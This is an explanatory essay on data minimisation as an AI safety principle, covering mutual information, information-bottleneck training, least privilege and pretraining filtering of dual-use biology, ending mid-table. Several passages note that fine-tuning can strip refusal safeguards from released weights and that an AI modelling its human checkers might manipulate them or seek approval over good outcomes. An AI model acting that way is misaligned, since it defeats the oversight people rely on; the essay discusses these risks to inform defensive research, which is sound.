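# Limiting What an AI Model Learns: Data Minimisation as a Safety Principle

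## What it means to limit what a model learns

Limiting what an AI model learns means training it to acquire the information and skills its task requires and as little else as possible. The idea draws on data minimisation, the rule in data protection law that an organisation should process no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. Applied to a model, the rule would also cover facts about viruses, the wording of a particular letter, or the ability to break into a computer. Developers of large models mostly train on huge amounts of varied text instead, and then try to control what the finished model does. Researchers disagree about whether the narrower approach can work, partly because "what a model learns" can mean several things.

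### How training puts knowledge into a model

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. The training software gives it a stretch of text, such as "The nurse took the patient's", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The software then computes an error, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next, "temperature". (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The average error over the training text is the training objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to raise or, in this case, lower.

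A model learns through changes to its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of AI capabilities and risks, weights are the strengths of the connections between a model's many small processing nodes. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, not in a separate collection of documents.

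A model passes each sentence it receives through a series of layers of nodes. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a representation, which the model uses to compute its output. In an image model, the early layers tend to represent edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones faces or whole objects. The model computes new representations for every input using the same weights.

Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining comes first. It takes weeks or months, uses billions or trillions of examples, and gives the model a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a chosen dataset, such as radiological images, to improve the model in one area or change how it responds. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A model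 can have a capability without using it, so one that developers have fine-tuned to refuse questions about poisons may still be able to answer them.

The next-word objective applies equally to every subject. The error falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the text, whether that text is a virology paper, a recipe or a stranger's phone number. A developer who never specifically asked for virology has therefore still trained the model to predict any virology in the text. Deciding which of the model's knowledge is surplus requires comparing it with the job people want the model to do, such as answering customers' letters. The job and the objective are nearly the same for a narrow classifier, but they can be very different for a language model.

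### Bits and mutual information

Measuring a surplus takes a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity gives, on average, about another. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X to begin with and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

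Suppose half of a shop's customers are over forty, and a label in its records agrees with the truth 90% of the time, for older and younger customers alike. Before anyone reads the label, the uncertainty about a customer is 1 bit. Afterwards there is still a one-in-ten chance that the label is wrong, which leaves

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The label therefore carries about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003) reaches the same figure in a textbook example about a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten. In the lecture notes *Channel Capacity*, Roweis (2005) derives the general formula for a fair bit, which is 1 minus the uncertainty that the errors leave.

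A yes-or-no label that is right half the time carries no information, since a coin toss would do as well, and one that is right 99% of the time carries about 0.92 bits. Accuracy alone can mislead. If nine customers in ten were over forty, labelling every customer "over forty" would be right 90% of the time but carry no information. The experiments below therefore compare a model's accuracy with that of the best blind guess.

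### Three kinds of surplus

A model may learn attributes of its input that its task doesn't require. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to classify photographs of faces by gender, then trained a second network to predict race from the first one's representation of each photograph. The second network was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race, even though gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the collection. With another collection, of 500 people, they could identify the person from a gender classifier's representation 34% of the time, compared with just over 1% for guessing. Similarly, they could use the representations of a model trained to predict review scores to identify which of 137 reviewers had written a review 33% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing.

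Then there are details of single training examples, which sit in the weights: a phone number, a paragraph from one letter. Not everything a model can repeat belongs here. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the case of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that produces the right digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. Their remedy is a subtraction. Write X for the training data, P for the true general pattern behind it and M for the trained model. Excess memorisation, which they call unintended memorisation, is then

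H(X | P) − H(X | P, M).

The first term is the uncertainty about the training data that remains for someone who knows the general pattern. The second is the uncertainty that remains when that person also has the model. The difference is the information the weights contain about these particular examples beyond the general pattern.

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation. The models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). That figure depends on the set-up: in similar experiments with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a fitted value of only about 0.78. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and around 7 terabytes of training text. If the higher figure holds at that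 size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. That is too little to hold the whole corpus but enough for a great many phone numbers.

People who work on catastrophic misuse worry about models learning whole skills that their task doesn't require. A firm that wants help with refunds will usually start from a pretrained model that can also write software and discuss viruses. Some of these skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. Researchers measure skills with tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons-maker would need.

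People often confuse these three, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to another. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset outgrows a model's capacity, the model holds less information about individual texts and relies more on general patterns. Adding thousands of virology papers should therefore reduce excess memorisation of each paper while improving the model's skill at virology. A developer who showed that a model had memorised nothing would not have shown whether it could help someone make a weapon.

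Taking data away gives mixed results too. When O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology before training, their models did much worse on questions about it. Song and Shmatikov trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, but their second network still recovered race from the classifier's representations about 61% of the time, almost as often as before. Limiting the variety of faces did not remove the attribute because general-purpose visual features happen to reveal it. A mathematical theorem about representations concerns what an observer can infer about the model's current input, and it does not follow that the weights must contain instructions for anything.

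### The safety argument

The argument for limiting what a model learns as a safety measure is that nobody can misuse what the model never learned, steal it along with the weights, or extract it by tampering with the model later.

The usual safeguards, refusal training and output filters, restrict what a model outputs but, as Roland and colleagues point out, leave the underlying capability intact. They can work well enough while a company keeps the weights on its own machines and monitors the traffic. But someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist such tampering and report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo these defences. A developer who publishes weights also cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore hypothesise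 that harmful behaviour will be much harder to elicit from a model that was unable to learn the unsafe knowledge during pretraining.

Leaving a subject out of a model's training data can make it much harder for an attacker to get help with that subject, but not impossible, because the model can still gain the knowledge later. An attacker with the weights can continue training the model on the missing subject. Someone can also supply the information in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when it was provided this way. Experiments have to establish how much harder the attacker's task becomes. Filtering also affects honest users, since a virologist loses the same help as a terrorist.

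Most developers would combine limits on what a model learns with other safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers use safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

### From least privilege to least knowledge

Computer security has had a version of this argument since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that a program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. They compared the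 principle to the military's "need-to-know" rule.

In their airline example, a reservation agent needs the authority to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. He does not need to print the full passenger list, and the airline may want to withhold that authority so that a police request for the list goes to a manager.

Printing a list is a definite action, so a computer can check every attempt at it against a table of permissions. Knowledge is harder to restrict because it isn't already divided into separate privileges. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that anyone applying the principle to machine learning must first make that division. They count the ability to infer one attribute as one privilege, which makes a formal version of the principle possible. This approach suits a photograph with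 a handful of labelled attributes, but it suits virology less well, because virology shares its chemistry and statistics with plenty of harmless work and has no obvious boundary.

Capabilities are also harder to take away from a model. The glossary of the 1975 paper defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use some object, and an administrator can revoke that access by cancelling the ticket. A model's capability is an ability that training has built into its weights. Trying to remove it, which researchers call unlearning, means altering the weights without damaging whatever else they do.

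Withholding a fact from a model does little good if the model can infer it from the facts that remain. Saltzer and Schroeder described a small instance of this problem: a user allowed to read only averages from a salary file might work out individual salaries by statistical tests. They set the problem aside, but that is hard to do with a model that can reason from what it has learned.

Finally, ordinary training produces one set of weights for everybody, so it can't give each user different rights the way an airline can with its clerks. Roland and colleagues describe separately trained models for different groups of users as the gold standard, but consider them prohibitively expensive.

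### Where a developer can set the limit

A developer can intervene in four places. The first is the data, where the developer can leave out material on an unwanted subject. The second is the training objective, which can include a penalty for surplus information. The third is the weights, where the developer can steer unwanted knowledge into a part that operators can switch off, or try to erase it after training. The fourth is use, which the developer can restrict through refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules without limiting what the model learns.

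Another of the eight principles from 1975 helps distinguish the proposals. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything they forgot about would stay inaccessible. A developer who deletes a list of dangerous subjects from the training data is working by exclusion, and whatever the list omits stays in the data. Including only what a purpose requires would be working by permission, which is safer in principle but far more demanding, because someone has to know what the purpose requires.

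There are four views on these choices. Some researchers would write the limit into the training objective, so that training penalises a model for each bit of information it keeps about its input. Others would keep unwanted material out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to weights that operators can remove. A third group, drawing on data protection law, would have developers state a purpose first and derive the limit from it, at whatever stage they enforce it. A fourth group would let models learn broadly, because they think useful and dangerous knowledge overlap too much to separate, and would limit what people can do with the models instead.

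## The view that the training objective should set the limit

A developer can set the limit in the training objective by naming a target for the model to predict and penalising the model for every bit of information it keeps about its input. Only information that helps predict the target is then worth keeping, so the developer doesn't have to list what the model shouldn't learn. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this is permission rather than exclusion. The best-developed version is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999 as a general method for summarising data. Tishby later used it as the basis for a theory of how neural networks learn.

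### What a task needs from its input

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, start from the difference in size between an input and its label. A photograph may hold millions of bits, while the label "cat" or "dog" holds one, so most of the photograph can't be informative about the label. They describe the goal of supervised learning (training on inputs paired with correct answers) as capturing the relevant part of the input and representing it compactly. The choice of label determines which part is irrelevant, so nobody has to mark it by hand.

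A model computes a representation Z from an input X without seeing the target Y. Z therefore can't hold more information about Y than X does, which is written I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Z is sufficient when the two are equal, meaning that it has lost nothing that bears on the target. An exact copy of the input is also sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't limit what the representation keeps. A minimal sufficient representation is the sufficient one with the smallest I(X; Z). It can be computed from any other sufficient representation, and in that sense it contains only what the task requires.

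Exact minimal sufficient representations exist only for special kinds of data. Tishby and his co-authors therefore relaxed the definition in two ways: Z may lose some of the relevant information, and it may depend partly on chance. Training then looks for the representation that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term penalises each bit the representation keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit it provides about the target. The developer chooses β, which sets how many bits about the input they will accept in return for one bit about the target. When β is close to zero, the best representation is blank, and when β is very large, the best representation keeps nearly everything relevant, however many bits about the input that takes.

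Tishby and Zaslavsky also argue that compression improves predictions. A network learns from a limited sample, so some of the patterns it finds are there only by chance. They cite a bound on how much one can overestimate, from n examples, the information a representation carries about the target. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X; Z). One more bit in the representation doubles K, so keeping the bound the same takes four times as many examples. If this worst case resembles what happens in practice, surplus information makes a model less accurate on new inputs, and a developer loses nothing by removing it.

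### An input with a shape and a colour

Suppose each input is a picture of a square or a circle, coloured red or blue. Two independent fair coin tosses decide the shape and colour, so the picture holds 2 bits. The label is binary and matches the shape 90% of the time. The shape therefore gives about 0.53 bits of information about the label, as in the example of the shop's records of its customers' ages, and the colour gives none.

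A representation that keeps only the shape holds half as much information as one that keeps everything, and it loses no information about the label. A third option is to store the shape but flip it at random 10% of the time, which reduces the information stored about the input to 0.53 bits. The stored shape matches the label when the shape is not flipped and the true shape agrees with the label, or when the shape is flipped and the true shape disagrees with the label. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the stored shape provides 0.32 bits of information about the label.

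| What the representation keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Exact shape | 1 | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.59 |
| Shape, flipped 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.32 | −0.11 | −0.43 |

A lower objective is better, so the blurred shape does better at β = 2 and the exact shape does better at β = 3. The two are equal at a β of about 2.2, where the exact shape's 1 − 0.53β matches the blurred shape's 0.53 − 0.32β. At β = 3, flipping the shape very rarely does slightly better than keeping it exact. The best flip rate there is about 0.6%, and it shrinks towards zero as β grows. Keeping the colour too adds 1 to the objective at every β, because it adds one bit of information that isn't useful.

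Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, generalise the point about colour. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but carries no information about the target. For any sufficient representation, they prove that

I(Z; nuisance) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(X; Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, or the bits kept minus the bits the task can use. If the label always matched the shape, a representation of the shape alone would have a surplus of zero, and nobody could learn anything from it about the colour or any other nuisance. In a case like Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier, race was nearly a nuisance, so a network close to the minimum would have revealed very little about it.

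The guarantee covers only information that is useless for predicting the target. If the colour had carried some information about the label, the objective would have rewarded the model for keeping part of it, however private the colour was. Stadler and colleagues formalised a related difficulty as an impossibility theorem for least-privilege learning.

### Training with a bottleneck

Anyone can calculate the mutual information between two coin tosses by hand, but doing so for photographs would require the probability of every possible photograph. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* by replacing both mutual information terms with bounds that a computer can estimate from examples.

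Their network has two parts. An encoder reads the image and produces a small cloud of possible representations, described by a centre and a spread, instead of a single point. The software draws one point at random from the cloud, and a decoder has to predict the label from that point alone. The loss for each image is

−log q(y | z) + β × KL(p(z | x), r(z)).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, where q(y | z) is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct label. In the second term, p(z | x) is the cloud for this image, r(z) is a fixed standard cloud that is the same for every image, and KL measures how far apart the two are. If every image produced the standard cloud, the drawn point would reveal nothing about the image. Making an image's cloud more distinctive increases the KL term, whose average is never less than I(X; Z). Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed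 minimum for the bottleneck objective. In this version β multiplies the KL term, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of Tishby's convention.

Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The compressed network misclassified 1.13% of new images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. Errors rose sharply once the representation held less than about 3.3 bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart, but the best results came when it held between 10 and 100 bits. These measurements are upper bounds, so the real surplus may have been smaller. Even so, a developer who tuned the network for accuracy would have stopped compressing it well before the minimum.

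They also compressed each image into two numbers. At an intermediate setting, the clouds for different images of the same digit overlapped so much that an observer would have had trouble telling which image the network had seen. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give the error rate at that setting as 3.44%. The compression protected privacy, but in this case it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

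Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, made the minimum itself the goal. He suspected that several well-known faults of neural networks, including overconfidence and the ability to memorise meaningless labels, come from keeping too much information about the training data. A representation holds what he calls the minimum necessary information when

I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z),

that is, when it contains everything relevant and not one bit more. His training objective is to minimise

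I(X; Z | Y) − γ I(Y; Z).

The new first term counts the bits that the representation keeps about the input beyond what the label already reveals. For the exact shape in the example, it is 0.47 bits. The number γ has the same role as β, and the two objectives are equivalent when γ = β − 1. Fischer's objective gives a tighter bound in practice, and its first term is zero when the representation keeps no surplus bits, so a developer can estimate how many remain.

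Zero can be reached exactly only when the input completely determines the label. Collections of labelled photographs usually meet this condition, since each photograph has one label. If a label matches the shape only 90% of the time, a representation can hold at most 0.64 bits about the label for each bit it keeps about the input.

On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories, Fischer's networks settled at an estimated 3.3 bits, the theoretical minimum for ten categories, when he set γ to 1. They were more accurate than ordinary networks and harder to fool with doctored images. Compressing further greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, his best network at the minimum setting got 97.51% right and his best at a looser setting got 97.06%. He then replaced the clothing labels with random ones, which the networks could only memorise.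 Ordinary networks began to do so after about 40 passes through the data, but the compressed networks, at all but the loosest settings, had learned nothing after 100.

These results are the strongest evidence for the view, because they show that a network can improve while discarding surplus information. They come from small image datasets with ten possible labels, where nearly everything in the input is surplus.

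### From representations to weights

The safety argument is mostly about what a thief or a tamperer could get out of the weights, which a bottleneck on representations doesn't directly limit. Achille and Soatto moved the bottleneck to the weights. Their objective is

prediction error + β I(w; D),

where w stands for the weights and D for the training data. The penalty now falls on every bit that the weights hold about the data.

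They justify penalising information in the weights by splitting the ordinary prediction error into four parts. The first three are the unavoidable error, the error from missing part of the general pattern, and the error from using the weights inefficiently. The fourth is subtracted from these, and is roughly what Morris and colleagues later measured as excess memorisation, applied to the training labels. A network can therefore always reduce its training error by memorising, and the penalty cancels that incentive.

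The penalty can separate memorising from learning because a general pattern takes a fixed amount of information to store, however many examples illustrate it, while a list of random labels grows with every example. With ten classes and 50,000 images, the list takes about 166,000 bits. Achille and Soatto trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and found that, as they raised the penalty, the networks switched abruptly from memorising everything to learning nothing, at about the point the theory predicted. With the real labels, the information needed to fit the data levelled off as they added more examples.

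In practice, nobody can compute I(w; D) directly, because that would require knowing what weights training would have produced on every other possible dataset. Achille and Soatto instead add random noise to the weights during training, and the training process determines how much noise each weight can tolerate. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) base their definition on the same idea in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* A weight holds no information about the task if scrambling it leaves the error unchanged, and a great deal if changing it slightly raises the error a lot. The number of bits depends on a reference distribution that the researcher picks beforehand, so a network, unlike a coin toss, has no single true information content.

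Achille and colleagues also prove that their measure for the weights sets an upper bound on a corresponding measure for representations, so a developer who limits the weights also gets some limit on representations. They prove that the reverse doesn't hold, so the penalty on weights is more relevant for a model whose weights might leak.

Even so, it discourages only excess memorisation. It leaves alone any general pattern that earns its keep, and that includes skill at virology.

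### Does ordinary training compress by itself?

All these methods add something to training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training already compresses without an added penalty. If that were generally true, developers would get data minimisation without using any of these methods.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied a network small enough to examine completely. It had 12 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, and layers that narrowed from 12 nodes to 2. They trained it 50 times from different random starting points. To estimate mutual information, they divided each node's range of outputs into 30 bins and counted which patterns landed in which bins. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, for thousands of passes, they lost information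 about the input but kept most of their information about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these stages fitting and compression. Training software estimates each adjustment from a small random sample of examples, and they argued that this randomness removes irrelevant details from the network. They believed compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit, though they noted that the finding needed checking on larger problems. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also destroyed relevant information.

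Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 with experiments that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe in detail. Saxe's group repeated the original experiment with a different activation function, the fixed curve that each node applies to its total input. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. Its usual replacement, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is flat on only one side. The tanh network compressed as before. The ReLU network performed about as well, but none of its ReLU layers compressed. A larger pair of networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference.

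Saxe's group also tested the claim that randomness in training drives compression. They removed that randomness by training networks on all the examples at once, and the tanh network still compressed. A tanh network given only 30% of the data overfitted badly but also compressed, while some simple linear networks generalised well without compressing. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions in these experiments, which weakens the case that training for accuracy will also produce minimal representations.

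Both sides' measurements have a more basic problem. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same representation. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, two different inputs almost never give exactly the same one. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the input can therefore be recovered perfectly from its representation. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true mutual information is 12 bits in every layer before, during and after training. (For inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite.) Since it can't fall, the binning must have produced the falling curves. With narrower bins, the curves do flatten out towards 12 bits.

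The binned measurements did reflect a real change, though. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that inputs with the same label move closer together during training, until many of them share a bin. In experiments by Goldfeld's group, networks with noise added to every node, for which the mutual information is meaningful, showed real compression for the same reason. In a network without noise, the differences between representations become very small but don't disappear, so someone who can read the exact numbers may still be able to recover the colour. This is also why Alemi's and Fischer's methods add randomness to the representation itself.

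Mutual information also ignores how hard the bits are to read. Scrambling a representation reversibly doesn't change its mutual information. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes this in arguing that the theory can't fully capture what a model is able to learn. A developer could therefore report the same number of bits for a representation that anyone can read and for one that would defeat every practical attack.

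Later experiments made the answer more complicated than yes or no. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the bins to each network's outputs and found compression even with activation functions that do not flatten out. The amount varied a lot with the random starting point, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress when the task contains irrelevant information. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021), which looks at information in the weights, reports fitting followed by compression with all four activation functions tested, including ReLU. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of the field, calls the results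 on representations inconsistent.

Ordinary training seems to compress in many settings, but the amount depends on design choices and luck. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to add the penalty.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Until recently, nearly all this evidence came from small classifiers. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured the same quantities in large language models, using a faster method related to binning and 10,000 samples of web text. Nobody can estimate probabilities for whole documents, so they treated the last one to four tokens of the preceding text as the input and a similarly short stretch of the following text as the target.

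The researchers followed OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish snapshots from different points in training. The version with 7 billion parameters went through both of Tishby's phases, first gaining information about the following text and then slowly losing information about the preceding text. The 32-billion version did much the same. The 1-billion version gained information but never compressed properly, and it slowly moved away from the theoretical optimum. Across 47 published models, those that held more bits about the target per bit about the input tended to score higher on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

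Conklin and colleagues' results are good evidence that large models discard information as they learn, but weaker evidence that they minimise it in the sense a safety argument needs. The researchers judge compression against next-word prediction over general web text, so a model could be close to optimal on their measure and still retain a great deal of information about virology. They also measured only ordinary training, with no added penalty.

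One finding by Conklin and colleagues shows why the bottleneck doesn't fit language models well. For single tokens, the models lost information about the input but kept information about the output, while for stretches of three or four tokens they lost both. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because the input and the target are nearly the same kind of thing. A photograph and its label are different kinds of thing, but a sentence is first the target and then part of the input, so it is hard to compress one without compressing the other.

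Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, looked for surplus information directly. They showed a picture of several objects to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. The answer needs one bit of information. They then trained simple classifiers to read other facts from the models' internal representations. The classifiers recovered almost everything with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects, which the question never mentioned.

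Some of this information reached the output. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affected the answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used more of the top scores, they could also work out the sphere's size and material and, to some degree, facts about other objects. Many companies let customers see the top 20 scores, so this kind of leak doesn't require access to the weights.

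The architecture is part of the explanation, because the models Fedzechkina and colleagues studied carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, which tends to preserve detail. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also raise a problem of principle. A bottleneck is optimal for a specific target, and a general-purpose model has to be ready for targets that nobody knows in advance, such as a question about the background. The researchers leave open what a bottleneck's target should be for such a model.

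Adding an explicit penalty to a large model is also hard in practice. According to *IBNorm* (2025), the usual methods need extra networks to estimate mutual information, require a great many samples to do it accurately, and are often unstable at large scale. It proposes encouraging compression through normalisation, a routine rescaling step inside the network. *FlowNIB* (2025) changes the objective over the course of training, first rewarding the model for preserving its input and later for predicting its target. This makes the mutual information terms easier to work with, but it never penalises the model for keeping surplus information, so it isn't a method of minimisation.

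*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, where training rewards a language model for correct answers. This gives the bottleneck a better-defined target, because irrelevant details of a question are easier to identify when one answer is correct. But this kind of training starts from a pretrained model, and a bottleneck on the model's reasoning doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining.

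### Why next-word prediction excludes so little

The bottleneck treats information as irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the target, and in pretraining the target is whatever text comes next. Almost any fact helps to predict some text. A patient's name on the first page of a report helps to predict the same name on the third. Very few facts are like the colour in the example, which took one bit to encode and never helped predict the target.

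A penalty on the weights can still keep a model from storing facts that add more to the penalty than they remove from prediction error, and a rough calculation shows which ones. A random ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits. If the model hasn't stored it, the number adds 33 bits of prediction error each time it appears in the training text. Storing it takes 33 bits in the weights, which are multiplied by β in the penalty. If the number appears n times, storing it removes 33n bits of error and adds 33β to the penalty, so storing it lowers the total when n is greater than β. The same rule holds for any fact that the model can't work out from others, however many bits it holds.

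With β at 100, the model would forget a private person's phone number that appears on three web pages and keep a helpline's number that appears on thousands. This is an attractive way to protect personal data, and it is consistent with Fischer's experiment, in which compressed networks did not learn random labels. But it would make the model less accurate if accuracy sometimes depends on rare details, as some theorems about memorisation imply.

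The rule is much less helpful for dangerous skills, because it sorts facts by how often they are useful, regardless of what they are useful for. Much of virology appears in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a developer who raised β until the model lost that knowledge would first have removed everything rarer, including the treatment of uncommon diseases and most of local history. The model would keep general methods, such as statistics or laboratory technique, the longest, because they apply across many subjects.

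The developer could choose a narrower target. A model that only has to approve or reject refund requests can discard nearly everything in a customer's letter, so the bottleneck would work much as it did for pictures of clothes. But such a model couldn't write the reply. To write fluently, it needs something like next-word training on a broad range of text, and it would learn the virology during that training. The developer could also keep the broad target and stop counting the model's errors on virology papers, so that training didn't reward learning them. But somebody would then have to decide which papers those are, and the limit would come from sorting the data.

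## The view that unwanted knowledge should be kept out of training

Some developers name a subject that a model should be bad at, the forget domain, and try to keep the model good at everything else, the retain domain, rather than look for the minimum a task needs. A refund assistant built this way could still learn recipes, local history and most of chemistry, but not virology. This is exclusion in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. It is attractive because developers only have to recognise the unwanted subject when it appears, without working out what a general-purpose model is for.

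### Early proposals to withhold knowledge

The idea is older than today's language models, and its first advocates worried mostly about what an AI might learn about people. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) used the title term for a limit that would stop an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allow it only a crude model. His main example was human minds. An AI that understood its programmers in detail could manipulate them, and one that simulated people closely enough might create simulations that could suffer, a danger he called "mindcrime".

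Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew how to build such a limit, because most facts are linked to many others. Suppose an AI had to predict everything in the world except the contents of your basement. To predict the rest accurately, it might construct something that functioned as a model of your basement without technically being one. He thought a rough exclusion might still be good enough for most practical purposes. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues more pessimistically that a capable AI may have to undo the exclusion to do its job.

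Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a different reason in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. If an advanced AI with no model of human beings designs a city's transit system, and the people who check the plans like them, their approval is decent evidence that the plans are good. If the AI does have a model of human beings, the plans may only be good at winning approval. Leaving out knowledge of people therefore makes human checks more trustworthy, whether or not the AI would ever try to manipulate anyone.

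In 2025 Skladany proposed barring data on human weaknesses from AI training. A model that has learned less about what makes people gullible or compulsive should be worse at exploiting them. But almost everything people write is evidence of how people think, and a filter that removed it all would leave very little to train on.

In recent experiments, researchers have mostly filtered out technical subjects instead, which are easier to recognise in a text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, laboratory methods are a better target for filtering than human weaknesses.

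### Filtering whole documents

The simplest way to filter is to delete every document on the unwanted subject before training. A corpus may hold hundreds of millions of documents, so it is difficult to find the unwanted ones without too much computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to approve most documents for training and a slower classifier to check the rest.

To make the list, they started from 24,453 scientific papers that the designers of an existing test had picked out as close to its subject, an area of biology with dangerous uses. A large language model went through the papers they had set aside for building the filter, extracted technical terms that are rare in ordinary text, and then checked that each term was relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in about 66,000 papers on the rest of biology, which left 6,178. A plain text search then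 identified documents containing fewer than two of these terms. These documents, almost 92% of the total, stayed in the training data.

The remaining documents could go to the classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 198,000 examples. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, in case the same knowledge appeared in those forms.

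Developers have to choose the classifier probability above which a document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly set it at about 1%, which removed 4.96% of documents from the last part of the training data. A threshold of 50% removed 2.02%. The classifier is useful because the word list is imprecise. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of those on the subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on the subject. More than a third of the test documents were on the subject. The subject is much rarer in ordinary web text, so the share of false alarms there is probably higher.

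Building the filters and running both steps on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mix with more instructional and specialist material. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second.

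Two tests measured knowledge of the forget domain. The first was ordinary multiple choice with four answers. The second presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them as continuations of the question. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General average |
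|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
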